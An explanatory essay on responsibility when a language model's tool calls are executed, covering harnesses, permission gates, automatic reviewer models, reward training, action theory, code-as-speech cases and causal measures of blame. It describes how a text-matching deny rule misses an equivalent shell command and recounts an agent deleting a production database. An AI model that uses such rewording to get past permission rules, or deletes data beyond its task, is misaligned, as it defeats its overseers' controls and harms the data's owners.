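# Who is responsible when a language model's output is executed by a tool

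## How a model's output becomes an action

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. By itself, it produces only text. Software companies now connect these models to other programs, which read the text and carry out the instructions in it, such as deleting a file, making a payment or sending a message. The model and the program around it, running in a loop, form an AI agent. When an agent's action causes harm, people disagree about who is responsible, and part of the disagreement is about what the model did. Proponents of the token argument say that a model only emits tokens (the small units of text it produces one at a time), so whatever the executing program does is not the model's doing. Critics reply that when text directs a program, it is a cause of what the program does.

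Several parties help turn a model's output into an action. The model developer trains the model. The harness maker writes the harness, the program around the model, which some writers call a scaffold. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes the harness as translating the model's outputs into actions and the outcomes of those actions back into inputs. A tool is a function or outside service that the harness calls on the model's behalf, and another company, such as a cloud provider, often operates it. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and grants it access. The user gives the agent a task.

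### Tokens and sampling

A token is a word or part of a word. Given all the tokens so far, the network computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*T* is a setting called temperature. A low value concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high value spreads it out. The network only supplies these probabilities. A sampling program, which takes a few lines of ordinary code, draws one token according to them, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

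Because a model's output is sampled at random, the same input can lead to different actions. Educated Guesswork's blog post *Let's build a tool-using agent* demonstrates this with a thermometer tool that requires the name of a room. When the user asked for the current temperature without naming a room, the model sometimes produced a call for the "living room" and sometimes asked which room the user meant.

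The programmer who writes the harness can limit what the model outputs. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers using its GPT models, describes a strict mode that makes calls follow a format the programmer has defined. Programmers can also pick a function and force the model to call it, so that the model supplies only the details. Anthropic's *Define tools*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, also describes forced calls but lists them as unavailable for recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

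### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its cloud storage, and an employee asks the agent to delete a storage volume (a disk rented from a provider). The example is invented, but the software company PocketOS suffered a real loss of this kind. The tool call and its result follow the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* and use JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data.

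| Step | Text | Who writes or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | `{"name": "delete_volume", "description": "Permanently deletes a storage volume.", "input_schema": {"type": "object", "properties": {"volume_id": {"type": "string"}}, "required": ["volume_id"]}}` | Harness maker or deployer |
| Request | `Delete the storage volume vol-204.` | User |
| Tool call | `{"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_01", "name": "delete_volume", "input": {"volume_id": "vol-204"}}` | Model, running on the model developer's servers |
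| Parsing | `name: delete_volume, volume_id: vol-204` | Harness maker's code |
| Permission gate | `delete_volume vol-204. This action requires approval. Proceed?` | Harness maker writes the prompt, deployer sets the rules, user answers |
| Execution | `DELETE /volumes/vol-204`, sent with the company's access key | Harness sends it, deployer supplied the key, storage provider carries it out |
| Result | `{"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_01", "content": "Volume vol-204 deleted"}` | Storage provider's reply, which the harness wraps |
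| Final answer | `Volume vol-204 no longer exists.` | Model |

The tool definition reaches the model as text. Anthropic's servers combine the tool definitions and any customer instructions into a system prompt, a block of instructions that precedes the conversation. OpenAI does much the same, in a syntax its models were trained on. The network then receives the definition and the employee's request as a single sequence of tokens, so the wording of the definition matters a good deal. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance", and a harness maker who described this tool as one that "cleans up" volumes would change the odds of a deletion.

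The model's output is text at first. According to Anthropic's system prompt, a program picks the tool call out of it with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching strings of characters. The customer's harness then receives the call as a structured block, with a signal that the model has stopped to use a tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own", and OpenAI tells programmers that when a call arrives, "you must execute it and return the result".

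A harness maker can build a permission gate between the parser and the tool. The agent on Educated Guesswork has none, so its harness runs any call whose name it recognises. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work, has an elaborate gate with rules that deny a call, ask a person about it or allow it. The harness checks the rules in that order and applies the first match, so an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. Anthropic says the rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". A deny rule therefore stops any call that it matches, whatever the model emits, while an instruction in the prompt never to delete anything only makes the model less likely to emit a deletion.

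A gate is different from a sandbox, which limits what a running process can reach. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) lists the two as separate parts of a harness because either can fail without the other. A process can stay inside its sandbox and still destroy something there that nobody authorised it to touch, and a cautious approval policy cannot contain a process that has escaped. In the example, a sandbox without network access would have stopped the request from reaching the storage provider even after the employee clicked yes.

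The model receives the tool's definition and, later, the result, but not the tool's code or, in this design, the access key. It keeps no memory between runs, so the harness must send back the whole conversation with the result attached before the model can respond. If the response contains another tool call, the process repeats. The harness returns errors and refusals as input in the same way, so blocking one call does not necessarily end the attempt. Anthropic notes that Claude will retry an invalid call two or three times with corrections. In Claude Code, a user who refuses an action can attach a comment, and the agent then continues working.

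### The same text in a chat window

If the model prints the tool call from the table in an ordinary chat program with no storage tool, the employee sees text in curly brackets and the volume is unaffected. In the code on Educated Guesswork, a single test determines whether the output becomes an action. If the output contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool; otherwise it prints the text.

In the post's second case, the harness runs a tool for turning on the heating, but nothing happens because no heater is connected. The function only returned the sentence "The heat is now on", and the model's reply to the user was that it had turned on the heat. The returned text was the model's only evidence, and it would have been the same with a real boiler attached. So the model's text alone is never enough to cause the deletion, and the token argument is right about that part of the machinery.

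### Arrangements that move the boundary

In the worked example, the deployer's side ran both the loop and the tool call. Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers define and run, though it gives no figures. Other tools, including web search and one form of code execution, run on Anthropic's servers. A single request may set off several of these operations before any response comes back, and the customer's application usually receives notice of each one after it has finished. In those cases, a gate in the customer's harness cannot block the operation, and the customer's control lies in the earlier choice to enable the tool.

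Model developers also rent out the harness. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a ready-made one, and *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a version in which Anthropic runs the loop while the tools run on machines the customer controls. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, can run locally or in the cloud, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| Arrangement | Who runs the loop | Where the tool call runs |
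|---|---|---|
| Customer's own harness, customer's tools | Customer | Customer's systems |
| Customer's own harness, Anthropic's server tools | Anthropic, within one request | Anthropic's servers |
| Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic | Managed sandbox |
| Claude Managed Agents, self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic | Customer's systems, or a sandbox provider's |
| Codex on the command line | User's machine | User's machine, inside a sandbox |
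| Codex cloud | OpenAI | OpenAI's containers |

When a model writes code for a tool to run, a person who approves the call approves the whole program at once. OpenAI gives the example of a tool that executes arbitrary Python. The argument of such a call is a program, which could delete a single volume or every volume on a list. In *Programmatic Tool Calling*, a guide to programs that call other tools, OpenAI recommends direct calls for work that needs approval. Claude Code has a comparable feature, Code Mode. When automatic review is on, a reviewing model checks the program once before it runs and does not check the tool calls inside it.

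Shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, pose a related problem. A rule that checks a command's text can miss a differently written command with the same effect. For example, a rule that denies commands beginning with `git push`, which uploads code, does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

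When a model controls a screen, its output describes the effect less directly. The harness sends the model a picture of the screen, and the model responds with operations to perform, such as opening a page or clicking at a certain position. The output for clicking a button marked "Delete" may not contain the word "delete". With Anthropic's screen and browser tools, the customer's application performs the operation. According to OpenAI's description of Codex's automatic reviewer, requests to let the agent control an application still go to the user, even when the reviewer handles other approvals.

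With automatic approval, a second model reviews actions instead of a person. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, this is now the built-in starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Some actions, such as reading files and editing them in the working directory, mostly skip the review. For most other actions that no rule has already settled, the second model reads the user's messages and the pending call, and blocks whatever goes beyond the request. By default, it blocks the deletion of a resource that holds data if the agent did not create that resource in the session, unless a more specific rule applies or the user named the resource. The employee in the example named vol-204, so this rule would not stop the deletion, but it would have if the employee had written "free up some storage" instead. After three blocks in a row, or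 twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user for approval.

Codex has a similar reviewer, but approval requests go to the user by default. Both products can also run without approvals. Anthropic cautions that its automatic mode "does not guarantee safety". For most actions in that mode, the human decision is someone's earlier choice to accept the mode for the session, and nobody reviews the individual action, such as a deletion, before it runs.

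### One company in several roles

The parties in the worked example are roles, and a single company may hold more than one. Gertler and colleagues note that some popular programming harnesses come from model developers, such as Claude Code and Codex, and others from makers of code editors, such as Cursor. One of the benchmarks they cite ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 inside Cursor's harness. In that case, Anthropic determined the odds of each token, and Cursor's maker decided how to read the tokens and what to run. With Claude Code, Anthropic does both and also supplies the reviewing model.

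Joint ownership also makes the line between model and harness harder to draw. Gertler and colleagues exclude from the harness both the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the thing acted upon, such as the company's storage. They concede that the boundary is not always sharp, because developers train models with particular harnesses. Anthropic advertises this joint development in *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, which offers customers a harness that "evolves alongside the model".

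Even when a deployer buys everything from one vendor, it decides which credentials the agent holds. For Claude Code, an administrator can also fix settings that employees cannot override, including one that switches off automatic approval. The user makes the request, answers any prompts, and may choose the permission mode if the administrator has left that open. The storage provider controls what an access key permits and whether a deleted volume can be restored.

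### Four senses of "responsible"

If the company turns out to have needed vol-204, the question of who is responsible can mean at least four things.

Something is causally responsible for a loss if it helped bring the loss about, whether or not it has a mind or is at fault. A power cut, for example, can be causally responsible for lost data. Several causes can be responsible for the same loss.

To blame someone is to make the moral judgment that they acted badly and could have been expected to act otherwise. The employee's request helped cause the deletion, but the employee may not deserve blame if a colleague had assured everyone that the volume was empty.

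Legal liability means owing compensation or facing punishment under the law. A business can be liable without being to blame, because some rules make it pay for harm that none of its people could reasonably have prevented.

Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position. The administrator who looks after the company's backups has this duty before anything goes wrong, and can neglect it for years without causing any loss.

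Vendors' technical documents mostly use "responsible" in the role sense, to specify who does a task. Anthropic writes that where a tool runs "determines what your application is responsible for". If the customer runs the tool, the application has to execute the call and return the result. This assigns a programming task but doesn't settle who deserves blame or who has to pay when the task goes wrong.

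## Is producing tokens a way of acting?

Written out in steps, the token argument runs as follows:

1. The model's only output is tokens.
2. Tokens change nothing until another program reads and executes them.
3. What that program does is its own doing, or the doing of the people who set it up.
4. So the deletion of a storage volume is not the model's doing, and the model is not responsible for it.

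The worked example of vol-204 supports steps 1 and 2. Step 3 is the disputed one, and people defend it in three ways.

Some say that a language model only predicts. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) describes how language models operate as "probabilistic input-output mappings learned from data" and denies that drawing a token at random is a choice. If a model only predicts, it has no aim that an action such as a deletion could serve, which counts against blaming it. This doesn't affect its causal responsibility, because predictions have effects, as when a published forecast that a bank will fail starts the run that ruins it.

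Others say that the model only produces text. Modular's *agent harnesses*, a page in a software company's handbook, states that "a request isn't an execution". If that is right, something other than the model carried out the deletion, but the model could still have done something by making the request.

A third group points to the people who connected the text to tools. After a coding agent deleted a company's production database in 2026, programmers argued online that nobody should have left such a powerful access key where the agent could use it. If they are right, the people who set up the connection are responsible for it, but the model may also have acted.

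### Prediction and reward

Model developers begin by training a network on a large, fixed body of text. The training program adjusts the weights, written θ, to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t in the training text, and p_θ is the probability that the network gives it after reading the tokens before it. The sum is larger when the network gives higher probabilities to the tokens that came next. The formula does not measure the effects of the text. If the training data includes the line `DELETE /volumes/vol-204`, the network becomes more likely to produce that line in similar contexts, but no storage provider receives a request. "Only predicts" is a fair description of a network at this stage.

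Many developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores what the model does and adjusts the weights to raise the score. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, give the objective for agents as the largest possible value of

J(θ) = E_{τ∼π_θ} [ Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

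τ is a complete run of T steps, including the model's outputs and whatever the tools did in response. The model, π_θ, produces an output a_t when its surroundings are in state s_t, and R is the reward for that step. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over runs that the model generates. In the survey's scheme, an output is either text, which doesn't change the surroundings, or an action, which queries a tool or changes something. Rewards can come at the end of the task or along the way, and one of the survey's examples is a program passing its tests.

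Suppose a developer is training a model to repair software. The model receives a broken program and a shell, the harness runs each command the model produces, and tests check the program at the end. GRPO, a common training method, samples several attempts at the same task and compares them. According to *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), it subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of four attempts pass and score 1, and the other two score 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the passing attempts get +1 and the failing ones get −1. Every token the model produced in an attempt gets that attempt's number. Training then makes the tokens from passing attempts more likely and those from failing attempts less likely, with a limit on the size of each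 change.

The score depends on what happened after the tools ran. If a fault in the harness had stopped the edit from reaching the file, the same tokens would have scored 0 and become less likely. This kind of training therefore selects weights for the effects of the tool calls they produce, and the description "only predicts" omits this. Keshet's statement that sampling "is not used during training and is applied only at inference" (when people use the finished model) is true of training on fixed text but not of reinforcement learning, where the average in the formula is taken over outputs sampled from the model during training.

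Not every tool-using model has this history. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong et al., 2026) divides methods for tool use into prompting, supervised learning and reward-driven training. A model that learned to write tool calls from recorded examples is still imitating text, even if a tool executes its output. Reward-driven training also doesn't always depend on what a tool call does. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to select the correct format and arguments for a tool, which a program can check without running the tool.

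Selecting something for its effects does not show that it intends them either. Farmers have selected wheat for its yield for thousands of years, but wheat does not intend to feed anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory that words are about things because of their function. Even if the theory fits the words a model produces, it leaves open whether the model uses them intentionally.

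Reinforcement learning textbooks use "agent", "policy" and "action" for any system that maps situations to outputs, including a table of numbers that plays noughts and crosses. Zhang and colleagues describe language models trained with reinforcement learning as "autonomous decision-makers", but the objective they give would look the same for the table. Blame seems to require intentions or understanding, and showing that a model has them would take evidence beyond these terms and the training objective.

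Keshet's conclusion also depends more on a claim about meaning than on sampling. In his view, a model's output is like a thermometer reading, which is about the temperature only for the people who read it. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake in the way a person who misjudges the temperature has. Critics can cite reward training against anyone who infers from the word "predicts" alone that a model has no aims, but it doesn't directly answer Keshet's claim about meaning.

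### Moving, speaking and giving orders

The "only text" version assumes that a thing does only what it produces directly. Donald Davidson's essay "Agency" (1971) is a problem for this assumption, because people directly produce very little. In one of his examples, a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. She only moves her hand, and the poison does the rest. Davidson argues that moving her hand and killing the king are one action under two descriptions. He calls such bodily movements primitive actions, and concludes that "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature."

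An employee who deletes vol-204 by hand only presses some keys, and the keyboard, the operating system and the storage provider do the rest. The employee has still deleted the volume, so the fact that a model only produced text does not excuse it either.

Joel Feinberg's "Action and Responsibility" (1965) calls this habit of speech the accordion effect, because a speaker can squeeze the description of an action down to a small movement or stretch it to include the consequences. If Peter turns a key, opens a door and startles Paul, a speaker can say that he turned a key or that he startled Paul. What an AI agent does can be described just as flexibly, as emitting forty tokens or as deleting a month of customer bookings.

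Davidson applied the accordion effect only to agents, however. When a ball breaks a window, he took this to mean only that the ball's movement caused the breakage. On his account, someone acts only if they do something intentionally under some description. Someone who tips out a cup of coffee, believing it holds tea, has spilled the coffee, because they meant to tip out the cup. If the coffee spills because a passer-by jogs their arm, the person holding the cup has not acted. *Transforming Agency* (2024) applies a similar contrast to language models. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, while being pushed towards it by the wind is an event, and a system's output does not automatically count as an action.

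On Davidson's account, the distance between the tokens and the deletion doesn't clear the model, since everyone's effects lie at some distance from what they do directly. The account does give another reason to clear it, which is that an intention behind the tokens has not been established. Part of the disagreement is about what "act" means. *The Disappearing Agent and the Phenomenology of Agency* (Hu, 2024) describes a common-sense picture, in which actions are intentional and controlled, and a scientific one, in which they are caused events like any others. Producing a token fits the scientific picture as well as moving a finger does.

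In *How to Do Things with Words*, lectures delivered in 1955 and published in 1962, J. L. Austin argued that saying something can be a way of acting. Someone who says "I bet you five pounds" in the right circumstances is making a bet, not just reporting one. Austin distinguished saying something meaningful (the locutionary act) from what a speaker does in saying it, such as warning or ordering (the illocutionary act), and from affecting the listener by saying it, such as alarming them (the perlocutionary act).

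*Doing Things With Words*, a blog post on Austin, argues that only part of this holds for language models. When a model prints "you should evacuate", readers may leave the building, so the text can have the effects of a warning. But according to the post, the model has not warned anyone, because it has no intention, commitment or authority behind the words. This is stricter about intention than Austin, who held that a person who promises in bad faith has still promised, although the promise is defective. He was firmer about standing, and held that a passer-by who smashes a bottle against a new ship and calls out a name has not named it.

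A deployer gives a tool call something like standing by registering the tool and supplying the access key, so that text in the right format counts as a command. But Austin's procedures depend on people recognising them, and the harness runs the call whether or not anyone recognises it as a command. In this respect, making a tool call is more like pressing a switch than making a bet.

Giving orders is a harder case for the token argument. If a manager phones a technician and says, "Delete vol-204," she has only made sounds, and the technician does the deleting. Yet few people would accept "I only talked" as an excuse. If that excuse fails for the manager, it can't work for the model, which is more directly connected to the deletion. The technician could have refused, whereas a harness without a permission gate runs every valid call it receives.

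The best reply is that the manager had intentions and the model may not. She knew what a deletion was, wanted this one and expected the technician to obey. If a parrot had squawked the same words at a voice-controlled computer, nobody would say the parrot had ordered anything. This is a good reply, but it replaces the "only text" excuse with the absence of intention, which would equally excuse a machine that pressed the button with a metal finger. A reward-trained model is also more like a parrot whose owner fed it a seed each time a file disappeared. That parrot's squawks would have been selected for causing deletions, though people could still reasonably doubt that it meant to delete anything.

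A defender of the token argument can also say that the agent acted and the model did not. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. In this usage, "the agent deleted the volume" is true even if the model alone only produced text. Trott argues in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* that when a model answers sums correctly with the help of a calculator program, the claim that "LLMs can do" arithmetic is at best under-specified. "The model deleted the volume" is under-specified in the same way, because it leaves out the harness. Even if the model only wrote text, that does not excuse the agent that the company deployed.

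### Computer code as speech and as function

American courts faced a related question decades ago, when defendants and programmers claimed that the First Amendment protected code as speech. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a government licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The government stressed that code can control a computer directly. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein, holding that code programmers use to exchange ideas does not lose its protection because it can also control a computer. The judges observed that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said this should not give the government unlimited power over speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government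 relaxed its rules before any final ruling, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against publishing DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs. Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted the program. The judges held that Congress could regulate what the program did, as distinct from what it expressed. They contrasted code, which can make a computer carry out a task at once, with a recipe or a blueprint, which has no practical result until a person has understood it, decided to use it and acted.

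The same court had earlier decided a case in which a person, rather than a machine, carried out the instructions. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), a company sold software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and urged them to follow its signals without second-guessing. The judges declined to treat those signals as fully protected speech, because the company meant them to work without the customer's mind or will intervening.

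By this reasoning, a tool call is closer to a recipe if it waits for an attentive person's approval, and closer to DeCSS if it runs automatically. A user who approves every prompt without reading it is much like the customers in *Vartuli*. The rulings suggest that text can be both expression and operation. They are of limited use beyond that because they concern what a government may restrict, they involved human publishers and sellers, and no judge had to decide whether a program had acted.

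### Rashid's four criteria

Some scholars judge when output becomes action by the circumstances of the output, without considering the model's mind. Rashid (2026), in *From Recommender to Actor*, proposes four criteria: causal efficacy, autonomy, irreversibility and moral salience. His post about the paper, *When the Machine Starts to Act*, rephrases them as plain questions. If the answer to all of them is yes, Rashid regards the system as holding "delegated executable authority". He says he is not claiming that machines are conscious or morally responsible.

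The table applies his questions to three tool calls: a web search, an email that the agent saves as a draft, and the deletion of vol-204.

| Criterion | Web search | Draft email | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal efficacy: can the system change something outside itself? | Barely; the search company logs a query | Slightly; a new draft appears in a folder | Yes |
| Autonomy: does it choose the means? | Usually; it picks the search terms | Yes; it picks the wording | No, if the user named vol-204; yes, if the user wrote "free up some storage" |
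| Irreversibility: would the consequences be hard to undo? | Rarely, unless the query contains a secret | No; the user can discard the draft | Yes, unless a backup exists |
| Moral salience: does it matter for people, rights, resources, institutions or trust? | Rarely | Little, until someone sends it | Yes, if people depend on the data |

The results for the search and the draft are sensible, and sending the email would change several of the answers. The result for the deletion is more awkward, because the most destructive call in the table fails the autonomy question when the user names the volume. The agent then has little choice of means. The same call passes when the request is vaguer. A backup also changes the result, although the storage provider may keep one without the model receiving any sign of it.

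Irreversibility and moral salience are also odd requirements for action in general. Switching on a lamp is trivial and reversible, but it is still an action. Rashid's criteria are more convincing as a guide to which outputs need oversight. He himself recommends keeping records that let people reconstruct how an action came about, providing chances to interrupt or reverse it, and limiting what a system may do merely because a user asks.

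### The people who made the connection

The claim that people connected the text to tools does not depend on what the model did, so the objections to the other versions do not affect it. But it does not show that the model did not act, as its defenders sometimes want it to. When a dog bites a visitor because its owner left the gate open, the owner is responsible, but the dog still did the biting. Similarly, a company can be responsible for giving an agent an unrestricted key even if the agent's deletion of the volume fully meets Davidson's criteria for action. Keshet denies that models can bear responsibility and assigns it to designers, deployers, users and institutions.

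Programmers who make this argument after an accident usually blame the deployer, because the deployer supplied the key. Reward training extends the argument to the model developer. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents built on language models as optimised for text prediction first and then "retrofitted for control through tools and orchestration". A developer that trains a model on the results of its tool calls does part of that retrofitting before any deployer connects the model to a storage account.

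## Do the tokens cause the effect?

Critics of the token argument reply that when tokens drive a program, they are a cause of what it does. If the critics are right, step 3 of the argument is correct that the executing program and the people who set it up caused the deletion, but the model also caused it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have devised tests for what counts as a cause, which can be tried on a single hypothetical loss.

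### Four conditions for one loss

An employee asks an agent to free up some storage. The company then loses vol-204, which held a month of customer bookings and had no backup. Four things came together:

- The model emitted a call to delete vol-204.
- The harness ran the call without asking anyone.
- The credential (the access key) was too broad. It let the agent delete any volume, although the agent only needed to delete temporary files.
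- The storage provider's service deleted the volume without asking the account's owner to confirm.

Assume that the employee and the owner would both have refused if anyone had asked them. Let M, H, C and S stand for the call, the harness, the credential and the service, each with the value 1 if the condition held and 0 if it did not. The loss L is then

L = min(M, H, C, S)

so it happens only when all four conditions hold.

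Under the but-for test, something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where courts decide who must compensate whom for an injury. The bookings would have survived if the model had asked which volumes were safe to delete. They would also have survived if the harness had issued a prompt, the key had been narrower, or the provider had required a confirmation step. The lack of each of these four safeguards passes the test, so "the harness did it" and "the model did it" are both true if "did it" means "caused it". They conflict only if "did it" means "was the only cause" in at least one of them.

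The missing prompt and the missing confirmation are absences, and some people hesitate to call an absence a cause. In Halpern's example, a doctor forgets to treat an assigned patient, and this is a cause of the patient still being sick the next day. Ninety-nine other doctors in the hospital also failed to treat him, but they were not assigned to him. Similarly, nobody in the next office stopped the deletion, but people expect a safeguard from a harness or a storage service, not from the neighbours.

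*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead emphasizes tool configurations, which it says are downstream of the agent's requests "and are therefore responsible for allowing that access". The key is a cause of the deletion, since a narrower one would have stopped it. But a broad key deletes nothing until a call arrives, so the model's call is also a cause.

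The but-for test is harder to apply to the call than to the key, because someone has to say what the model would have emitted instead. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles this by resampling. The program keeps every step before the one in question, redraws that step from the same model, lets the agent run to the end, and repeats this many times. If nine out of ten fresh draws also end with the loss of vol-204, the particular draw made little difference. The model's tendency to make such calls may still have mattered a great deal, since a different model in the same harness might have left the volume alone. "The model caused the loss" can therefore be a claim about one call or about the weights that made the call likely. The model developer has far more control over the weights than over any single draw.

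### When two agents send the same call

Suppose the company runs two agents, one for cleaning up files and one for cutting costs, through the same harness and with the same key. Both independently send a call to delete vol-204, and the calls arrive at the same moment. Either call alone would have destroyed the volume, so by the but-for test neither call caused the loss, which is hard to believe.

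A legal test called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set", can handle this. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described the test, and Richard Wright developed it under that name. A factor passes if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough alone. The clean-up agent's call, together with the harness, the key and the service, was enough to destroy the volume, and those three were not enough without a call. The clean-up agent's call therefore passes, as does the cost-cutting agent's call for the same reason. In the case with one agent, the set contains all four conditions, and each of them passes.

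Halpern objects that the test lacks a definition of "enough". Suppose the cost-cutting agent's call arrives a second late, and the service reports that no such volume exists. Most people would say that only the clean-up agent's call caused the loss. Yet the late call, together with the harness, the key and the service, still seems enough to guarantee that the volume is gone, because either the service deletes it when the call arrives or it is already gone. Halpern's own example is a woman who drinks poisoned tea and is shot dead before the poison works. Wright answers that the poison is a cause only if she was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition doesn't make the set any more sufficient, since she dies in any case.

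Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl tried to remove the ambiguity by writing the situation down as variables and equations before asking about causes. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simplified version of their definition. A factor is a cause of an outcome if it meets three requirements:

1. The factor and the outcome both really happened.
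2. If the factor had been different, and some chosen set of other variables had kept the values they really had, the outcome would not have happened.
3. The factor contains nothing superfluous. The model's call plus a polite closing sentence is not a cause, because the sentence was irrelevant.

The second requirement settles the case of the cost-cutting agent's late call. Suppose we add a variable for each agent that records whether its call deleted an intact volume. The late call did not, so its variable is "no". If we hold that variable at "no" and remove the clean-up agent's call, the volume survives, so the clean-up agent's call is a cause. If we remove the late call instead, the volume is still gone, whichever other variables are held at their actual values, so the late call is not a cause.

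This only works if something records which call reached the volume first. Halpern gives the example of a shooting, where the side on which the bullet entered can show who fired it. With two agents, the storage provider's log would provide similar evidence if it records the time and result of each call.

When the calls arrive together, the simplified definition counts the pair of calls as a cause and each call as only "part of" a cause. Halpern says that what people call causes in everyday language often correspond to such parts, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) notes that he later suggests treating "cause" and "part of a cause" as synonyms. Earlier versions of the definition count each call as a cause directly, because they also let us suppose, within limits, that other variables had values they did not really have. If we suppose that the cost-cutting agent made no call,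 the loss depends on the clean-up agent's call.

With one agent, it doesn't matter which version of the definition we use. Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause under all three, so the call, the harness, the key and the service are all causes.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

A plain "yes" for every condition is not very informative. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number for each cause, using an earlier version of the Halpern–Pearl definition:

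degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this factor alone. Something that is not a cause has a degree of 0. The paper's example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner takes it by 6–5, each of the six votes was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the winner takes it by 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

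| Case | Factor | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Model's call | 0 | 1 |
| One agent | Harness runs it unasked | 0 | 1 |
| One agent | Broad key | 0 | 1 |
| One agent | No confirmation by the service | 0 | 1 |
| Two agents, calls at the same moment | Each agent's call | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two agents, calls at the same moment | Shared harness, key and service | 0 | 1 each |

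A degree of 1 means that changing this one thing would have prevented the loss. The degrees are not shares of the loss, since the four in the first case add up to 4. Dividing a measured harm into shares takes a different kind of calculation.

The table also has the awkward implication that a company dilutes the responsibility of each agent's call by running more agents. If ten agents had sent the call at once, each call would have a degree of only 1/10, although the loss would have been just as certain. The company's broad key would still have a degree of 1. Halpern calls the measure naive and mentions 1/2^k as an alternative, but that would make the dilution worse, giving each of the ten calls a degree of 1/512.

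Degrees of responsibility take the facts as known. Chockler and Halpern reserve the word "blame" for a measure that depends on what someone believed before acting. It is the expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations the person thought possible:

degree of blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in a situation × probability of that situation)

Suppose the harness maker, which decided to ship a harness that runs deletions without asking first, thought there was a 5% chance that the other three conditions would ever hold together. Its decision would have a degree of responsibility of 1 if they did, and 0 if they didn't, because there would be no loss. Its degree of blame is therefore 1 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.95 = 0.05. If it had thought the chance was 50%, its degree of blame would be 0.5, even though the decision, the loss and the degree of responsibility would be the same.

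These figures assume a probability for all three conditions together. If a harness maker thought the conditions were independent and each 50% likely, it would put the chance of all three at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so its degree of blame would be only 0.125. When several companies rely on each other's safeguards in this way, each can have a full degree of responsibility for the loss and a very low degree of blame.

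A company could also lower its blame by not finding out how its customers set up their keys. Chockler and Halpern address this by letting the calculation use what someone should have believed instead of what they did believe. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor didn't know of the danger, so the blame is 0 when calculated from the doctor's actual beliefs, but it is high if the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked. If the risk of broad keys was equally well known, the calculation would not use the harness maker's 5% estimate, and the right figure might be closer to 0.5.

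Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, build a similar standard into their proposal for AI agents. They measure a party's causal contribution as

κ = P(harm in the run) − P(harm in the run without that party's decisions)

and assign responsibility only if a reasonably informed party in that role could have foreseen the harm. For the four conditions, each κ is 1 − 0 = 1, the same as the degree of responsibility. Unlike Chockler and Halpern, they then scale the responsibility of the parties so that it adds up to 1 in total, with any remainder going to institutions that could have closed the gap and did not. They accept that nobody can observe κ directly and that investigators would have to estimate it from records and reruns.

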